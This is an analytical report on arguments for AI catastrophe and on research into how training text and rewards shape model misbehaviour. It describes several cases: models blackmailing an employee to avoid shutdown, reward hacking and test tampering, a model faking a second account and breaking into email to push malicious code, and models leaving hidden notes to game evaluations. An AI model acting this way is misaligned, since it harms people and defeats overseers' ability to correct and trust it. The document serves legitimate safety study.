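Bostrom hedges many of his claims, and Gallow remarks that he never sets out the full argument for expecting catastrophe. Critics have had to do it for him. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* reconstructs the argument of the 2014 book as a series of numbered premises, beginning with the claim that people are likely to develop a superintelligence in the foreseeable future. For the paperclip story to come true, four things must hold of the same system:

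1. **It has a persistent goal.** It keeps working towards some state of affairs when circumstances change and when people get in its way.
2. **The goal has wide scope.** More resources always help at least a little, and no deadline or competing value tells the system to stop.
3. **The system has great capability.** It can obtain those resources even if people try to prevent it.
4. **The goal is at odds with human survival.** The system can achieve more of what it wants without us, and it cares too little about us for that to count against the plan.

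The heater company's complaints assistant shows why all four are necessary. In its worst form, it has the persistent goal of keeping the complaint count low. That goal conflicts with human survival, since eliminating all the customers would be the surest way to prevent complaints. But the assistant can do little beyond editing a website, and if its goal covers only this evening's count, a plan that takes years would not help achieve it.

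A person who thinks each premise is 70% likely, given the ones before it, should think all four together are about 24% likely, since 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24. They can therefore find every premise plausible yet doubt the conclusion. But a 24% risk of extinction would still be alarming.

*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the blog Computational Complexity, disputes the first premise. The reviewer questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences at all, but has no doubt that a crafty, sentient AI determined to destroy humanity could do so. According to the review, Yudkowsky and Soares think it useful to reason as if an AI had desires, without claiming that it literally does. Dung's definition of a goal takes the same approach, so the disagreement is about how AI systems behave. The argument applies to any system that behaves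 as though it had a persistent goal, even if it feels no desire, but the first premise fails for a system that does not behave this way.

One objection to the second premise is that an AI might get all it wanted and leave us in peace, especially with the rest of the universe available. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* that an AI can have both the Earth and the rest of the universe. People did not spare the chimpanzees' forests just because they had plenty of land elsewhere. An AI would give up a little by leaving us alone, so it would need some reason to do it. They add that even an AI that could be satisfied might need a whole solar system first.

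That reply leaves open how much concern for people would be enough. If a superintelligence would lose almost nothing by sparing the Earth, even slight concern for us might be reason enough to do so. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly. Much of their confidence in the fourth premise depends on that claim.

### A danger without malice

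On this view, checking an AI for signs of cruelty would miss the real danger. In *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Bostrom says the danger is a powerful, wholly nonhuman agent that lacks common sense and need not have evil motives. Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject is that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

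People could get in the machine's way because they are made of useful matter and live on a planet full of it, and because they might try to switch the machine off or build a rival to it. Bostrom considers a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people for years, while cooperation produced the most digits. Once it expected to calculate more by destroying humanity, it would attack at once. Its earlier cooperation would not have been evidence of goodwill, because its goal would have been the same throughout.

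The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that stories of AI takeover attribute an "alpha-male psychology" to machines. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, he argued that natural selection gave some primates a taste for domination and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Bostrom could accept nearly all of this, since the last point is close to the orthogonality thesis. The paperclip machine takes control because control is useful for making paperclips, not because it has a taste for domination. Pinker's objection works better against the idea that any intelligent machine would naturally be a megalomaniac than against the fear that AI will copy bad human examples. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about megalomaniacs and could have learned to imitate them without natural selection.

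The argument from indifference shows that an AI could cause catastrophe without malice, but not that malice is harmless. A machine that had learned to imitate a tyrant could be just as lethal without having an alien goal. Anyone who treats the wrong goal as the only serious danger must also claim that a superintelligence would lose any motives, good or bad, that it had picked up from people. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this when they say that its preferences would almost certainly conflict with ours however it was trained. If that is right, removing cruelty from the training text would accomplish very little. But if human kindness can survive the training of a superintelligence, human cruelty probably can too, and bad examples would still be dangerous.

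### From possible goals to likely ones

The orthogonality thesis implies only that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible. Even if a great many possible AI systems would be dangerous, that is little evidence of how likely developers are to build one, because they do not choose designs at random.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about AI switch between a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that intelligence and bad goals can go together. The strong claim is that we should expect almost no relationship between an AI's intelligence and its goals, so we would be extraordinarily lucky to get an AI with good goals. According to the essay, arguments for the weak claim have made the strong one seem better supported than it is, and this may have led people to give AI risk too much priority.

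Defenders of the orthogonality thesis agree that it is about which AIs are possible. Bostrom writes that it concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy in practice. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* says that the possible designs include nice AIs as well as paperclip makers, and that the thesis does not address which kind researchers would want to build. Defenders use the thesis to rule out the comforting idea that any sufficiently intelligent AI would reject a stupid goal and come to value all conscious life. It also rules out the opposite idea, that every AI must end up caring only for its own survival.

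They therefore need another argument to show that bad goals are likely. Bostrom argues that simple goals are easier to build. A programmer can define the goal of calculating the digits of pi in a few lines, but nobody has managed to write down everything that people value. This argument was more persuasive when researchers expected to program an AI's goals by hand. The developers of a language model do not have to define kindness, because the model learns a great deal about it from text. However, as the example of the AI that produced smiles shows, an AI can know what kindness is without being kind.

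Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead from training. Developers can reward only behaviour, so many different goals would do equally well during training. The goal a system ends up with might lead it to behave very differently once it had powers and choices it never had before. This makes a bad goal a real possibility but does not show how likely it is. To justify near-certainty, they also have to show that training does not favour the goals developers intended over the many others that would fit the same behaviour. Neither the orthogonality thesis nor the paperclip story can establish that, because it depends on how training works.

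### Gallow's test with random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks whether she would tend to seek survival, resources and the rest of Bostrom's list. He grants the pessimists that Sia has desires, although he thinks it fair to wonder why she must. He also grants that, unless her makers plan carefully, her desires are like a random draw from all possible desires. The second concession is generous, since training Sia for a task might well make her want to do that task.

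Gallow first argues that Bostrom's definition conflates two claims. One is that resources would be useful to Sia if she had them. The other is that it would be rational for her to pursue them, and only this second claim predicts what she will do. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get resources with only minor drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says that Sia's drawbacks are minor is already making assumptions about her desires.

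Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the definition has a different gap, because Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For instance, the claim that resources raise Sia's chance of success needs a baseline. That could be her chance if she did nothing, or her chance under her best alternative plan. A grab for resources might improve on the first baseline but not the second.

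Gallow proves that if Sia's desires are random, then for any two actions she is equally likely to prefer either one. But when she has three or more actions to choose from, some can be more likely than others to be her favourite. He finds three such biases.

The first bias is towards actions that leave less to chance. The value to Sia of an action with a certain outcome is a single random draw, while the value of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of two draws. Averages are less often extreme, so the coin toss is less often her favourite. If the values of outcomes come from the same bell curve with spread σ, the spread for an action is σ × √Σ P<sub>*A*</sub>(*W*)², where P<sub>*A*</sub>(*W*) is the probability that action *A* leads to outcome *W*. The spread is σ for the certain outcome and about 0.71σ for the coin toss. In an example with three actions, Gallow puts Sia's chances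 of choosing them at about 38%, 33% and 29%. It is unclear whether this bias would endanger people. A world without humans might be more predictable, but an attempt to get rid of them would not be, because nobody can be sure how they would respond.

The second bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose Sia can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that she will choose *a*. Keeping them lets her pick the better of two outcomes instead of limiting her to one. If the values of all three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, there is a two-in-three chance that the best is one of the two she can reach by keeping her desires. Gallow considers this bias the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

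*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes even that claim, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Once Sia drops a goal, she no longer has it, so she is not failing to pursue anything she wants. This argument better supports the claim that dropping a goal is not irrational than the claim that Sia would drop one. While she still wants paperclips, she can foresee that changing her goal would mean fewer of them, and a machine that follows the expected-utility rule would count that against the change.

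The third bias is towards actions that leave more choices for later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, today's prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so she will usually wait. Gallow shows that this bias, though it resembles a desire for power, can even favour risking death. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Playing leaves more possible choices for later, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play.

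Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, better technology or more resources. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. He concludes that the three biases "at best weakly support" the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

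A less comforting result of his is that when Sia has *n* possible actions, the chance that she chooses any particular one is at least 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>. If one of three actions would kill everybody, the chance that she chooses it is at least 25%. With ten actions the minimum is about 0.2%, which is still a high risk of extinction. But these figures depend on how finely we divide up her options, so we can't infer much from them about the real world.

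Defenders can reply that they worry about resources because resources put an agent in a better position for later decisions, and Gallow's one-off decisions leave this out. In the model that does include later decisions, Gallow finds a bias towards keeping options open.

His assumption about random desires is also open to question. Gallow treats the value Sia places on each possible world as independent of the value she places on any other. Even if we knew that she loves a world with a billion paperclips, we couldn't predict whether she would like a world with a billion and one. Hardly any desires of this kind resemble a goal that someone could train a system to pursue. Developers want systems that complete difficult projects, such as curing a disease or running a company, and more money and computing power help with most such projects. A superintelligence that came out of such training would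 be more likely than Sia to seek resources. It would also be more likely to want something its developers had intended, a possibility Gallow set aside at the start.

Random desires are therefore a poor guide either way. Gallow recommends spending less time on armchair speculation and more on finding out what desires future AI systems are likely to have, if any.

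## Evidence that text about AI shapes how models misbehave

One way to find out what goals AI systems are likely to have is to change their training text and see whether they behave differently. Text about AI is an obvious place to start because it connects the two threats. A model trained on many stories about machines resisting shutdown may copy those machines. It would then act like Bostrom's goal-directed optimiser, even though it had learned the behaviour from human writing.

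Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* describes a loop in which people write stories about how AI systems behave, the stories become training data, and the data shapes how AI systems behave. In March 2025 the AI researcher Alex Turner called the harmful version "self-fulfilling misalignment". Most of the evidence for it comes from small models trained from scratch on different text, and from Anthropic's investigation of why its Claude models resorted to blackmail in tests.

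### Training models on different text about AI

For *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained a set of language models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, and cost about $35,000 to train on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

One model was trained on ordinary web text. For a second, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove about 9% of the pretraining data, including most discussion of AI, along with unfriendly portrayals of other nonhuman intelligences. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of documents written by other AI models, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents took the form of news articles, research papers, film plots and science fiction, and each showed an AI choosing between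 good and bad behaviour. The AI chose bad behaviour in one model's documents and good behaviour in the other's.

The researchers then gave every model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or loyal to the model's own values while appearing to follow the developers. The bad option in each question would help with many different goals, such as by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, so the questions test for the behaviour Bostrom predicted. Each question came in four wordings, with the options in both orders, because small models often favour whichever option comes first.

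The added documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers drew the other 1,503 from a textbook on AI safety and wrote no documents for them, to see whether any effect would spread. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The last column shows the results after post-training, with the models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

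| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | Matching questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad AIs added in the last 9% of training | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Bad AIs added in the last 1% of training | 74% | 68% | 43% |
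| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

A model that answered at random would choose the bad option half the time, so the 45% for ordinary web text does not show a strong leaning towards evil. The clearest result is that the good examples reduced bad choices from 45% to 9%, worked nearly as well on the held-out questions, and still made a large difference after post-training.

Removing text about AI reduced bad choices on both sets of questions, which suggests that the real internet makes models worse. This is the experiment's closest test of that question. But the filter removed neutral and favourable text about AI as well as horror stories, so the result does not show that the horror stories caused the extra bad choices.

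The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. When the researchers spread them throughout training, bad choices rose from 45% to 51% on the matching questions and stayed at 40% on the held-out ones. After post-training, the model trained on text about bad AIs made bad choices 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. If so, adding more bad examples can sometimes make the finished assistant safer.

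However, when a model was trained on documents about bad AIs only near the end of its training, the harm was larger, spread to the held-out questions and survived post-training. In the final 1% of training, these documents made up half of the training text, a far larger share than on the internet. The result for the last 9% is harder to dismiss, because there they still made up only about 1% of the text. Nobody has explained why a tenth as many documents did more harm when they came late in training.

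Some other results from the same experiment limit what we can conclude from it:

- The researchers could afford only one training run for each mix of text. Their error bars reflect different wordings of the questions, and do not show how much the results would vary if they trained the same model again.
- Two openly available models of about the same size, OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, chose the bad option 8% and 13% of the time without having read any of these documents. Good examples are therefore not the only way to get a low score.
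- Kindly fiction worked much less well. The researchers tried rewriting old novels to include a good AI, so that Huckleberry Finn, for instance, had a steadfast AI companion. They suspect that their main documents did better because they closely resembled the test questions.

The last of these counts somewhat against Gawdat's hope that general kindness would be enough, although a larger model might learn more from Huckleberry Finn's companion. The model also only has to pick a letter in the test, and it may act differently when it has an email account and several steps to plan.

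### The blackmail tests

Anthropic's 2025 tests gave models an email account. In one version, a model worked for a fictional organisation with the goal of serving American interests. It learned from emails that an employee called Kyle was about to decommission it and that he was having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

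The researchers built the scenario to tempt the model. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to produce something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The 96% blackmail rate therefore shows what the model could do under strong temptation, but doesn't estimate how often it would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

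The model's reasoning in these tests reads like Bostrom's argument about survival, which makes it a strong illustration of what people fear from goal-directed optimisers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account of Anthropic's research, includes a transcript in which a model writes that its main goal is to serve American interests and that decommissioning would end its ability to do so. It concludes that it must prevent this and that the affair is its best leverage.

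But a model could write the same words because it had read the same or similar ones in a novel. The Next Web (2026) presents this as the simplest explanation, arguing that the test resembled the opening of a familiar kind of story and Claude acted as AIs do in those stories. The transcript fits both explanations, so we need other evidence to decide between them.

### Anthropic's explanation

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026) quotes the post.

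Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. Training for other skills might have taught the model something bad that spread to this situation. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, whereas the test put the model in charge of an inbox. They think the model treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go.

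Their evidence includes a related test in which a model had the chance to sabotage cancer research, and they replaced the name Claude with other names chosen at random. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under the other names, although it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. This fits the persona selection model, since safety training seems to have improved the character called Claude more than other characters the model can play. The result is weaker evidence about where the bad behaviour came from. If reward had given the model a tendency to seek power, and safety training had taught it to restrain that tendency when playing Claude, changing the name would have had the same effect.

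They also put several versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning, and their behaviour improved. If Anthropic's safety training had been accidentally rewarding blackmail, their behaviour should have got worse. But the experiment used tasks that targeted harmlessness. It did not include the large amount of reinforcement learning on programming and other skills that commercial models go through, so it hardly tests whether training for skills was at fault.

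### What reduced the misbehaviour

The rest of the evidence comes from Anthropic's attempts to fix the problem. The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests, kept only answers in which it did not misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of those. Its average rate of misbehaviour over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

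They then generated new answers by giving Claude extra instructions to think carefully about ethics and openness, and removed those instructions before training. In the new answers, Claude refused and explained why. Training on the best set of these answers reduced the rate to about 3%.

In a third set of examples, a user described their own dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by getting round the rules, and Claude, which faced no temptation itself, gave careful advice. Training on these examples worked as well as training on the best refusals, with about 1/28 of the text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader test of behaviour. Most of the benefit depended on a final step, in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

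The remedy most relevant to self-fulfilling misalignment used documents instead of conversations. The researchers trained a model on text about Claude's constitution and on fiction about AIs that behave admirably. None of it was about blackmail, and many of the stories described an AI staying calm in a difficult conversation. In the blackmail test, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This result is not comparable with the three-test average, so it does not show that documents worked less well than reasons. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

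Fiction therefore seems to have helped Claude more than it helped the small models in *Alignment Pretraining*. This could be because Anthropic's stories narrated the AI's reasons and state of mind, or because its models were more capable. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories matter.

### What a score of zero can show

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's own score is less impressive because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios that closely resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5, which was also trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

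Newer models have another advantage, which is that they may well have read about the blackmail test. The models Kutasov and colleagues used could not have, because they had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail results.

Models may also recognise tests they have never read about, since newer models often suspect they are being tested. This suspicion may not change how a model behaves, but an outsider who sees only good behaviour cannot tell whether it did.

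Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 out of 100 runs and behaves perfectly in all 96. Only the other four runs show what it does when it doesn't suspect a test. If it would resort to blackmail in 30% of such runs, the chance of seeing no blackmail in all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Finding no blackmail in 100 runs would then be little better evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test than finding none in four.

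Bad behaviour can also depend on other cues. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can leave models misbehaving only when the context contains certain triggers. In one experiment, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time when the prompt repeated an instruction from its training. Testers who don't know the trigger may never see that behaviour.

The scores are still some evidence, because the fall from 22% to 3% happened in models that had not read about the test. Suspicion alone does not easily explain the fall unless the new training also made the models more suspicious. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot rule out situations in which Claude would do serious harm on its own initiative.

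### Does the cure reveal the cause?

Even if the good stories improved Claude, that does not prove that bad stories had corrupted it. If the heater company gave its complaints assistant a thousand stories about conscientious clerks, the assistant might delete fewer complaints, even though it had learned to delete them because of how it was scored.

Simon Lermen, in *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, makes this objection to Anthropic's post on X. Lermen accepts that pretraining affects how models behave, and thinks it likely that some present misbehaviour is role-play. The dispute is over the narrower claim that stories about evil AI were the source. Lermen offers two other explanations that fit the same results:

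- Claude may have been imitating people. Human writing contains plenty of blackmail, and an employee who is about to lose a job and learns of the boss's affair is a stock character. The emails in the test all but supplied the plot.
- Reinforcement learning may have given Claude a weak drive for power, while its general knowledge told it that blackmail would work.

Training on many stories about admirable AIs could have overwhelmed the tendency whether the model was imitating a desperate employee or had learned a drive for power from reward. The difference matters for this report's question because the first would be a case of copying bad human behaviour, with no science fiction involved, while the second would be a case of pursuing the wrong goal.

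Several people defended Anthropic in the comments. One argued that the cause of a fault and its best remedy are separate questions, and that the stories are evidence about the cause because they show that pretraining-style text still affects behaviour after post-training. This makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible. It does not help to decide whether the model learned blackmail from text about evil AIs or text about human blackmailers, since pretraining data would have included both. The commenter agreed that the research had not shown that stories about misaligned AI were definitely the cause, and suspected that the contrived plot also played a large part.

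Anthropic does not seem to have answered Lermen publicly. In its technical account, the company wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. That is more careful than its post on X, but the post's bolder version is the one that spread. Futurism accused the company of blaming the internet, and Lermen pointed out that a company that trains a model on stories about killer robots is responsible for the result, whoever wrote the stories.

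OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published two months earlier, gave a more direct reason for doubt. Researchers took a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's commercial models, after ordinary pretraining. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good AIs from *Alignment Pretraining* and another on the same number about bad AIs, and left a third unchanged. They then trained all three in mathematics, programming and reasoning, but gave them no safety training.

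On the two-option questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original experiment. The gaps mostly disappeared in tests that were less like the documents. In a set of tests where the models worked as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

In the blackmail test, the copy trained on documents about good AIs behaved best, but the copy trained on documents about bad AIs also behaved substantially better than the one trained on neither. If stories about bad AIs can reduce blackmail, then a reduction after training on stories about good AIs is poor evidence that stories about bad AIs caused the blackmail. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on any text about the problem may make a model more sensitive to it, so that later training works better. They say it may also make the model better at recognising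 tests, but they did not measure this.

Their model had no safety training and was not Claude, so the result does not refute Anthropic's explanation. It also slightly favours Lermen's second alternative, because behaviour improved during reinforcement learning on every chat test except blackmail. Training in mathematics and programming may therefore discourage blackmail less than it discourages other misbehaviour, though this is far from showing that such training encourages blackmail.

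Settling the matter would require removing only the stories about evil AI from a large model's pretraining data and testing whether the model still resorted to blackmail. Tice and colleagues came closest, but their filter removed most text about AI, and their models were too small for the blackmail test. One of Tice's co-authors, commenting on Lermen's essay, called self-fulfilling misalignment a real phenomenon but thought it unclear whether it was the most important risk.

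### How easily later training outweighs the documents

In the second half of 2026, researchers studied how firmly documents fix a model's motives. The largest public test so far, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), used an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI could follow a charter that shares the work fairly and never mentions price, or it could choose the cheapest crew.

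The researchers trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of text about AIs that follow the charter. They then gave it 8,192 worked examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so the examples did not show which motive lay behind the choice. When the researchers made the two motives conflict, the model chose the fair crew 90% of the time. A model trained on text about AIs that maximise profit, then given the same examples, chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The text determined what each model learned from the examples, which is strong evidence that text about AI can supply a motive.

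The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the cheapest crew won although the charter favoured another. The first model had followed the charter 90% of the time, and this fell to 13%. When asked about the charter, it still described the rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before, so checking its motives through conversation would not have revealed the change.

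Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence. Another model was trained this way on voyages where both motives gave the same answer, and the documents about the charter raised its rate of following the charter by only 8 percentage points. Versions that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter and then still chose the cheaper crew.

This experiment has its own weaknesses. It relies mostly on single training runs in one artificial world, and Baines and colleagues expect that the leading companies have better methods than theirs. The contrary examples also covered the same task they used to test the model, whereas real post-training may never cover the situation that matters. Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail depends on such a gap in post-training.

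Other recent results are mixed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good character. The researchers hoped this would keep the model from misbehaving more widely if it later learned to cheat, but it did not. Edward James Young describes a more successful experiment on a 120-billion-parameter model, which used documents about AIs that misbehave only in a special mode switched on by a new symbol. This largely confined the model's misbehaviour to that mode. Text about bad AIs can therefore usefully affect where a fairly large model misbehaves.

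If a few examples in later training can outweigh many good stories about AI, they can presumably outweigh many bad ones too. That makes fiction about evil AIs a less worrying cause of catastrophe, provided later training covers the right situations and teaches the right lesson. It also means that a small flaw in later training could undo a good start. Geodesic Research, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, now thinks reinforcement learning on long tasks may be the most critical source of misalignment. It is trying to give models a good enough starting point to stay aligned through that training.

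## What rewards teach, and how a narrow lesson spreads

One flaw that can undo a good start is reward hacking. In the best-known example, from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored more than human players usually did.

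The agent driving the boat learned this trick from the game's score alone, with no human example to copy. It is harder to tell whether a language model learned to cheat from reward, because its training text describes almost every way that people cheat.

### How a cheat takes hold

A coding model can learn to cheat the same way the heater company's complaints assistant learned to delete complaints. The model's developers want programs that work, but they score each program by whether it passes a set of tests. A program that detects the tests and returns the expected answers without calculating anything also passes, so training makes the model more likely to write such programs.

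Whether cheating earns more than honest work depends on how hard the task is. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to a program that passes, 0 to one that fails, and −1 to a cheat it catches. If it catches one cheat in ten, cheating earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 on average. On an easy task that the model can do honestly 95% of the time, honest work earns 0.95, so training favours honesty. On a hard task that it can do only 30% of the time, honest work earns 0.3, so training favours the cheat. The grader would have to catch more than 35% of cheats to reverse that.

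Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, describes a similar pattern in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*. In his experience, models do easy tasks without cheating and cheat most when he pushes them to the limit of their ability, sometimes despite clear instructions not to. When he had many AIs work on one research project, one would eventually cheat and the others would build on its result. A more capable model may therefore cheat as much as an older one, because people will give it harder work. A fixed set of test tasks would not reveal this, since the tasks get easier for each new model.

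### How often models cheat, and who taught them

An experiment at OpenAI shows how much the grader matters. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family, both trained by reinforcement learning on the same kinds of programming task. One copy had a weak grader that did not detect when the model changed the tests, and by the end of training it cheated about 80% of the time. The other had a stricter grader and tried to cheat close to 0% of the time.

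Both copies started from the same model, so they had been trained on the same human text about programmers who cut corners. Only the grader can explain the difference between 80% and almost nothing. But the 80% rate is for a model whose grader let it get away with cheating throughout training, so we can't infer from it how often the models that companies release will cheat.

Greenblatt describes a trend in released models but gives no figures. He says that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated blatantly, and often cheated again when users asked them to fix it. He expected cheating to become rarer while the worst cases became more serious, and thinks this roughly happened until a recent rise that he had not expected. He points to OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which he reads as showing more of several kinds of misbehaviour than GPT-5.5.

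Two incidents from 2026 illustrate the more serious cases. In the first, the UK's AI Security Institute gave a Claude model a cybersecurity test with internet access. The model decided that getting malicious code into a public software project would help, and submitted some. When the project's maintainer objected, the model created a second account that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the model also broke into the maintainer's email. Greenblatt says the maintainer still refused, and recalls that the model then tried another submission.

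In the second incident, AI models inside OpenAI used a shared software system to leave each other notes that helped them do well on the company's tests. According to Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Greenblatt, this went on for more than a month before anyone noticed, and the models seem to have tried to start again after OpenAI stopped them.

The table compares what human examples and reward could each have contributed to these cases.

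| Case | What human examples could have taught | What reward could have taught |
|---|---|---|
| The boat circles for points | Nothing, since the agent learned only from the game | The whole trick |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes the expected test answers into its programs | That programmers sometimes do this | To do it again and again |
| The o3-mini model changes its tests | How to do it | Whether to do it |
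| Claude invents a user to vouch for its code | How people fake support online | To treat a refusal as an obstacle to finishing the test |
| OpenAI's models leave each other notes | How students share answers | To put test results above the rules |

Human writing could have supplied the method in every case except the boat. Only the o3-mini experiment separates the two causes, because it changed the grader and kept the starting model the same. The explanations in the other entries are plausible, but nobody has tested them.

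The two incidents also bear on whether reward produces habits or goals. Patel had found reward hacking less frightening when he thought that training strengthened only the specific tricks a model had used. On that view, a model that had learned to write test answers into its programs would keep doing so but would not start deceiving strangers. Greenblatt replies that repeating a learned trick describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet well, but that some later models have learned a general tendency to seek a high apparent score. He still suspects that most of the startling cases fairly closely resemble something in training.

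By Dung's test, a system has a goal rather than a habit if it finds another route when someone blocks the first. The Claude model that invented a user passes this test, but its goal seems to have covered only its current task, which makes it much narrower than a paperclip maximiser's goal.

### Examples written by other AIs

Models can also learn bad behaviour from other models. Companies often train a model on answers that another model has written, a cheap method called distillation. Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, tested the effect of including a few answers that involved cheating. Their task recorded separately whether a program passed its tests and whether its answer was mathematically correct, so they could measure cheating precisely. Models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of the examples contained cheating. The habit resurfaced during later reinforcement learning,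 which strengthened it and spread it to other kinds of task.

Removing bad examples from the training data may not be enough to prevent bad behaviour. Greenblatt recounts that Google DeepMind investigated why its Gemini models kept lamenting their own failures. The cause was the examples used in an earlier stage of training, not reinforcement learning, and the behaviour persisted even after researchers removed every example that looked gloomy.

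Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, described in an interview with Qureshi (2026) how his team trained a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although nothing in them referred to owls. The effect was strongest when both models were built from the same base model. A tendency that one model learns from reward could therefore reach its successor through training examples the first model wrote, even if no human had demonstrated the tendency and the text showed no visible trace of it.

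### From bad code to a bad character

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests may be a nuisance, but that alone does not threaten anyone's life. Emergent misalignment, which Betley, Evans and their colleagues discovered in 2025, is the greater worry.

Researchers trained GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs. The answers in the training data contained security flaws that the assistant did not mention. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or praised the Nazis.

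Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used Betley's method to measure the effect in four openly available models. They trained each one on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, then asked it eight open questions 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject. When they trained the same models on good advice about the same subjects as a control, at most 0.4% of the answers were misaligned, so the harm in the advice caused the change, not the subject or the extra training. Another AI model graded the answers, and eight provocative questions are a narrow test, so these rates do not show how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

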